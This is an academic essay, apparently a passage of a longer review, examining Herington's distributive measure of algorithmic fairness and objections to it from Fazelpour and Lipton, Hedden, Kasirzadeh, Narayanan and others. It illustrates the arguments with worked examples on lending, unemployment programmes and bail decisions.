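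Herington proposes two separate tests. The first measures how far the distribution among individuals departs from an ideal, such as equality or maximin. Since no real system achieves the ideal exactly, the second checks whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. In one example, every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority group. The grades vary little overall, so the class comes close to individual equality, and only a comparison of groups reveals the bias. By contrast, a bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan favours neither group, but the decisions no longer depend on applicants' ability to repay.

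One version of the group test for maximin compares the averages for the worst-off 5% in each group. In the modified policy 3, those averages are 50 in group 1 and 8 in group 2, so the test detects the badly off people hidden by the overall averages.

This is a serious objection to distributive fairness if Herington's "least well-off" means the group with the lowest average. Rawls provides some precedent for that reading because he compared the average expectations of social classes, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge. But economic position largely defines a social class, while a racial or gender group contains both rich and poor people. The objection is much weaker if Herington means individuals, although he would then need a separate test for inequality between groups.

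Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make the related criticism that the leading notions of fairness consider differences between groups but not within them. Like Herington, they recommend studying an algorithm's causal effect on inequality. This approach can be applied to inequality between groups or within them, provided the auditor has data on individuals as well as averages.

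### What a usable measure would need

Herington describes distributive fairness as a "new family of measures", and does not settle on one currency or one rule for every case. It is better understood as a framework than as a formula that an auditor could apply directly. Baumann and colleagues make the missing choices explicit: how to measure utility, which groups to compare, which features justify unequal claims, and which pattern of distribution is just. For a yes/no decision, they calculate a person's utility as follows:

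u = w₁₁dy + w₁₀d(1 − y) + w₀₁(1 − d)y + w₀₀(1 − d)(1 − y)

In the loan example, d is 1 if the applicant gets a loan and y is 1 if the applicant would repay. The weights are the values of the four possible outcomes, so w₁₁ is $2,000, w₁₀ is −$3,000 and the other two are zero. The weights can differ between groups, since the same loan may benefit one borrower more than another.

This formula measures what people gain or lose from the decisions, not how they stand afterwards. Policy 3 changes the two groups' positions by 10 and 2 points, policy 1 by 2 and 15, and policy 2 by 0 and −15. Equalising the gains therefore favours policy 3, whereas equalising the final positions favours policy 2. A policy that gave each group 5 points would equalise the gains but leave the original gap of 20 unchanged. Since Herington is concerned with overall equality, the formula should include the groups' starting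 positions.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, give a formula that does include it. They take each group's starting average score, add the average change that a selection policy produces in that group, and require the gap between the groups' new averages to stay below a chosen limit, α. Suppose group A has an average credit score of 700 and group B has 650. A lender gives loans to 80% of group A, which raises those borrowers' scores by 25 points on average, and to half of group B, which raises theirs by 20. The group averages are now 720 and 660. Both groups have gained, but the gap has grown from 50 to 60, so the policy fails if α is 50.

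They also study how much utility the lender loses under such a limit. In a single round, the strictest limits can take away almost all of it, even when the two groups' score distributions are nearly identical. Over many rounds, simple policies of investing in people's scores can remove the disparity at a low cost. The formula is precise enough to use, but it reduces people's prospects to one score. A limit on the gap alone also still permits levelling down.

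The inputs to any such formula are hard to obtain. An auditor needs to know how much of the chosen good each group has, how the algorithm will change decisions, and how those decisions will change people's lives. The last is a causal question, and past data do not directly show how a rejected applicant would have fared with a loan.

As an example of this work, Zezulka and Genin simulated how various algorithmic policies would affect the gap in long-term unemployment between women (43.6%) and men (39.7%). They used Swiss records from 2003 on roughly 100,000 unemployed people, including outcomes for six labour market programmes. Earlier research found that the effects of such programmes vary widely between programmes and groups of people, but that the Swiss strategy for assigning people to them was no better than random. More careful targeting could therefore bring gains.

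Requiring the risk predictions to satisfy statistical parity or equal true positive rates made the targeting of programmes less effective, both at reducing long-term unemployment overall and at closing the gender gap. Denying programmes to the people at highest risk, which advocates defend as efficient, was no more efficient than giving those people priority. Predicting how much each person would benefit from a programme, rather than their risk of staying unemployed, produced better results.

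These results are simulated for one country and cover a single currency and one pair of groups. In the same records, the long-term unemployment rate was 51.5% among non-citizens and 35.7% among citizens, a gap about four times as large as the one between women and men. An employment office that tracked only the gender gap would not know if its policy was widening the gap between citizens and non-citizens.

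## Later uses of the argument and objections to it

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 17 citations of Herington's paper in its 2026 record, compared with 80 for a paper at the same conference that makes a related argument. These counts include passing mentions. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make the clearest use of his argument in *Proceed with Caution*, where they draw a conclusion from his point about confounding that he did not draw himself.

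### Fairness measures as small-scale ideal theory

In the more widely cited conference paper, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton borrow political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world, then judge the actual world by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start with an injustice that people complain about, look for its causes, and treat ideals as hypotheses about what might help.

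Fazelpour and Lipton think most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair state of affairs, such as one in which race makes no difference to who gets a loan. They write a formula for the gap between that state and the actual one, then adjust the software until the gap shrinks. They never have to find out why the gap exists or who ought to close it.

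Herington also criticises the measures for ignoring causes, but he asks what the causal structure would have to be for a measure to detect injustice. Fazelpour and Lipton's worry remains even if an auditor has the right causal graph. If race affects schooling and schooling affects who gets hired, the graph could show how much of the racial gap in hiring runs through schooling, but not how much of it the employer has a duty to make up for. Distributive fairness leaves the same question open, since an auditor could show that a hiring policy widens inequality without knowing whether the employer or the school system should act.

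The two papers are most similar in how they treat the direction of a gap between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that most fairness metrics are symmetric, so they give the same result whichever group is ahead. In American higher education, the disparity between Asian and white students appears to favour Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while the disparity between white and Black students stems from discrimination. A parity measure treats both as the same kind of violation. Herington makes the same objection with his example of health support for older people.

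Fazelpour and Lipton also describe how removing a gap between men and women can disadvantage some women. Some learning methods hide gender from the software but still require it to select men and women at equal rates. Lipton and two colleagues tested such methods on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The software equalised the rates by favouring applicants who looked likely to be women, for example because they had chosen human-computer interaction, a subfield that has historically attracted more women. This disadvantaged women applying in machine learning, where there were fewer women. An auditor who applied distributive fairness only to the average benefit for men and for women would have missed this too.

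Their reading of the impossibility theorems is less convincing. They call the theorems "frank affirmations" that we do not live in an ideal world, because a decision-maker who controls only its own predictions cannot remove every disparity at once. That is true of a lender facing the effects of past exclusion. But the theorems hold regardless of why base rates differ, so they would apply to Herington's skin-lesion case even in a perfectly just society.

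Fazelpour and Lipton cite Glymour and Herington's earlier paper as part of the disagreement over how to define fairness, but they do not cite *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World*.

### The mortgage lender and the single mother

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine an American mortgage lender whose software predicts default very accurately. It gives applicants with the same credit risk the same result, whatever their race or gender. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare near her home or work. Two others are a couple living in a historically redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. A fourth is also a credit risk but has suffered no comparable injustice. If their risks are equally high, the software treats them alike and the lender refuses them all.

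Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach cite Herington for the claim that structural injustice confounds the relationship between applicants' features and their credit risk. They add that a lender might never notice the problem, because the predictions stay accurate as long as the injustice is stable. If social conditions improved, features such as a zip code would stop predicting default.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) develops a similar thought by comparing a predictive algorithm with a camera-based one. The predictive algorithm seems less fair because its data are evidence only in a world shaped by structural injustice, whereas camera footage would be evidence in any society. This explains what is troubling about zip codes, but it does not cover every case. Having little savings makes default more likely in any society, even when a particular group has little because of past exclusion. Software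 that relied on savings could therefore seem acceptable by this standard and still deny people loans because of the effects of that exclusion.

Herington responds to confounding by looking at the distribution of benefits and burdens. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the lender's procedure is unjust as well. Their starting point is the old principle that justice requires treating like cases alike, and the argument can be set out in five steps:

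1. A just procedure treats relevantly similar cases alike and relevantly different cases differently.
2. Structural injustice helps to explain the single mother's credit risk, but not the fourth applicant's.
3. That difference is morally relevant to how the lender should treat them.
4. The lender's procedure takes no account of it.
5. So the procedure is unjust, whatever the final distribution of loans.

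A formula shows where the third step does its work. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach discuss a condition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the difference between their chances of each outcome, which for a loan means their chances of approval. If d depends only on credit risk, the single mother and the fourth applicant are at distance 0 and must have the same chance. If d also reflects injustice and puts them 0.4 apart, their chances may differ by up to 40 percentage points. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach insist that choosing d takes moral and political judgment.

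Even a well-chosen d would not address the single mother's complaint, which is that the lender treated her like someone whose situation was different. The condition requires similar treatment for similar people by setting an upper limit on differences in treatment. It sets no lower limit, so a lender who refused everyone would satisfy it.

The third step is also the easiest to reject. Someone who thinks a lender should care only about repayment will say that all these applicants are alike, and the principle does not specify which differences matter. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that it needs support from a wider theory of justice. Their conclusion about procedure therefore depends on a substantive moral claim, but it is still not a claim about distribution. If a public fund later compensated the single mother for everything she lost when the lender refused her, she could still object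 that the lender had never considered why she had gaps in her employment, though this would be a much smaller grievance than losing a home.

They ask decision-makers to suspend belief in uncertain cases, gather more information and think about which applicants are truly alike. A loan officer might learn, for instance, that the mother has since found reliable childcare, so her old employment gaps are a poor guide to her future income. They don't conclude, however, that the lender must approve her loan. They also reject hiding race and gender from the software, because the lender then can't tell how far injustice shaped the results. An auditor applying distributive fairness would need the same information.

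Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach raise a further problem that Herington's wording does not address. Disadvantages can interact, so the injustice that Black women face may differ from the sum of what Black men and white women face. For example, in a population of four equal-sized groups, Black men and white women might each have an average wellbeing of 60, while Black women and white men each have 40. The average would then be 50 for each race and each gender. An auditor who compared the races and then the genders would find no inequality, even though Black women are 20 points behind white women.

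### Whether the algorithm is to blame

No published reply to Herington's paper appears to exist. The objections below, from Brian Hedden, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Arvind Narayanan, have broader targets but are relevant to his view. Narayanan does not cite the paper, and it is unclear whether Hedden or Kasirzadeh does.

Hedden, a philosopher, argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of the standard criteria are not requirements of fairness. In his central example, people receive coins with different, known chances of landing heads and are assigned to two rooms. An algorithm reads the chance off each coin and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No better prediction is possible from the available information, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in, so it seems perfectly fair.

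As an invented example, suppose each room holds 100 people. In room 1, 60 people have coins with an 80% chance of heads and 40 have coins with a 5% chance. In room 2, 50 have coins with a 70% chance and 50 have coins with a 30% chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, each room gets 50 heads, so even the base rates are equal.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
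| True positive rate | 96% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 70% |

The algorithm violates statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because coins with a given score land heads at that rate in either room. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

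The coin argument raises the objection that Herington blames a lender's software for an injustice it only records. If the algorithm in the coin case is fair and the gaps come from the coins, then the lender's accurate software may also be fair, and the gaps may come from society.

Herington has a good answer to this charge, because he and Hedden agree about more than it suggests. In an earlier abstract, Herington described the conditional measures as measuring the injustice of the contexts in which people use algorithms, so he too doubts that a violation reveals a fault in the algorithm. Distributive fairness concerns the effects of using an algorithm. A lender's practice of refusing everyone above a certain risk can deserve criticism even if its predictions are faultless.

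The remaining disagreement is over redress. Herington writes that injustice can make it legitimate for "sensitive attributes to cause classifications", and a classification can be either a score or a decision. Suppose a lender wants to help applicants from group 1 who have a 50% risk of default. If it gives them a score of 30%, half of them will still default, and the scores will no longer be calibrated. It could instead leave the scores alone and accept a higher risk from group 1 than from group 2. American law would not let a mortgage lender do this by race, but the example shows that redress requires different decisions, not inaccurate scores. Herington's case of affirmative action concerns decisions, so Hedden's argument does not refute it, but a version that adjusted the predictions themselves would be much harder to defend.

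### Injustice that redistribution may not reach

Kasirzadeh's objection is more fundamental because it concerns the idea of distribution itself. Her 2022 paper on structural injustice draws on Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who thought theories of justice paid too much attention to who has what. Young wanted them to examine the social processes behind a distribution as well, including who makes decisions and how a society divides work. On this view, redistribution cannot remedy some injustices.

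In a hypothetical warehouse, software assigns shifts, and Black and white workers receive the same hours and the same pay. But supervisors, nearly all of them white, decide what the software should aim for, and no worker can challenge a schedule. Redistributing hours or pay would not help, because nothing is wrong with how they are distributed.

A defender of Herington could reply that his list of possible currencies includes citizens' "status or power", which an auditor could extend to the workplace by counting who sets the schedules and who may appeal. The warehouse would then have a large racial gap. But Young thought of power as a relationship between people, which makes it a strange thing to distribute. If the company promoted enough Black workers to supervisor, the racial gap would disappear, but the other workers would still have no say.

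The single mother's case suggests the benefits and limits of a distributive remedy. A childcare grant, which redistributes resources, would help her a great deal, but it would not change the practice of designing jobs for people who have someone else to look after their children.

Hertweck and colleagues connect structural injustice with measurement differently. They define structural injustice as an unfair distribution, among groups, of departures from what one's preferred theory of distributive justice requires. An auditor can test for that pattern, which is hard to see in any single person's case. But as a response to Kasirzadeh, this definition partly changes the subject, because she and Young are concerned with the processes that produce such patterns. Hertweck and colleagues agree with her that meeting a statistical criterion does not prove that a system is just.

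Her objection still appears in recent technical work. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which stress-tests methods for correcting software controlled by an outside vendor, lists it among the limits of fairness metrics and does not claim that such metrics reveal structural injustice. The paper also repeats the criticism that researchers treat attributes such as race as fixed facts about individuals, when these attributes depend on institutions and relationships.

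Herington could accept all this and reply that a measure of an algorithm's effects need not explain the injustice around it. But he himself criticised the standard measures for overlooking causes. Distributive fairness would show an auditor whether a policy improved or worsened a group's position, which statistical parity cannot show, but the auditor would still need a separate account of the practices that keep disadvantaging the group.

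### Predictions, decisions and outcomes

Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks fairness belongs to the whole system that makes decisions, including the officials who act on the software's output, and that treating it as a statistical property of an algorithm is effectively a category error. For example, he cites a study of Kentucky by Megan Stevenson, who found that introducing risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, release rates rose similarly for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

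Suppose, for example, that 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants live in rural counties, and the rest live in urban ones. Release rates rise by 15 percentage points in rural counties and 5 points in urban counties, regardless of race. The overall increase is then 13 points for white defendants (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5) and 7 points for Black defendants (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5). An auditor who examined only the risk scores would not find the reason for this difference, which is where the defendants live.

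This supports Herington's decision to measure effects on people, but it also limits what an auditor can conclude from measuring them. If judges everywhere had responded in the same way to the same scores for the same defendants, there would have been no gap. The 6-point difference is an effect of introducing the tool into Kentucky's courts, and the tool might have a different effect in another state. So an auditor can't certify an algorithm as distributively fair for every setting, and a vendor could not honestly advertise it that way.

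Whether hiring looks fair also depends on how much of it an auditor examines. Narayanan observes that employers mostly use automated personality tests and one-way video interviews for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Each tool might treat its own applicants equally, so the burden on lower-income workers shows up only in a comparison of hiring across the whole labour market. Herington's concern with overall equality could accommodate that comparison, but only if the auditor looks beyond a single employer.

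Narayanan's other criticism is harder for Herington to accommodate. Narayanan asks whether courts' use of COMPAS would have been just if investigators had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they might commit could wrong all of them, whatever their race. He cites a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short periods of detention do such serious harm that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

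The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some people treat fairness as a comparative concept, concerned with how an algorithm treats one person or group relative to another. Distributive fairness is comparative in this way. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant without regard to the facts of their cases. The judge treats the defendants equally but violates the rights of all of them. Herington's priority for the least well-off offers a partial reply, because prisoners are often among the worst-off people in a society and the judge makes their position worse. But that priority doesn't capture the complaint that each defendant had a right to a proper hearing.

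Narayanan also doubts that scholars should settle how much inequality is acceptable. A 2016 investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan thinks that how far Amazon should go to offset the history of racial inequality in the United States is a question for democratic politics. Herington, by contrast, calls philosophers' debate about distributive justice "an underutilized resource" for work on fair machine learning.

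These positions are compatible if philosophers clarify the options and the public chooses among them. But Narayanan draws a practical warning from Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they learn what they care about only by choosing between particular policies. An auditor who asked a city council to name its currency of justice and the exact weight it gives to the worst-off would probably get a poor answer.

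The auditor could instead infer the weight from the council's choices. In the earlier example of three policies, a council that uses a weighted sum of the averages and prefers policy 3 to policy 1 must give the worse-off group more than 1.625 times the weight of the other, even if no one has stated a number. Presenting the council with several such choices would narrow the range of possible weights and show whether its members' preferences are consistent enough for any single weight to describe them.
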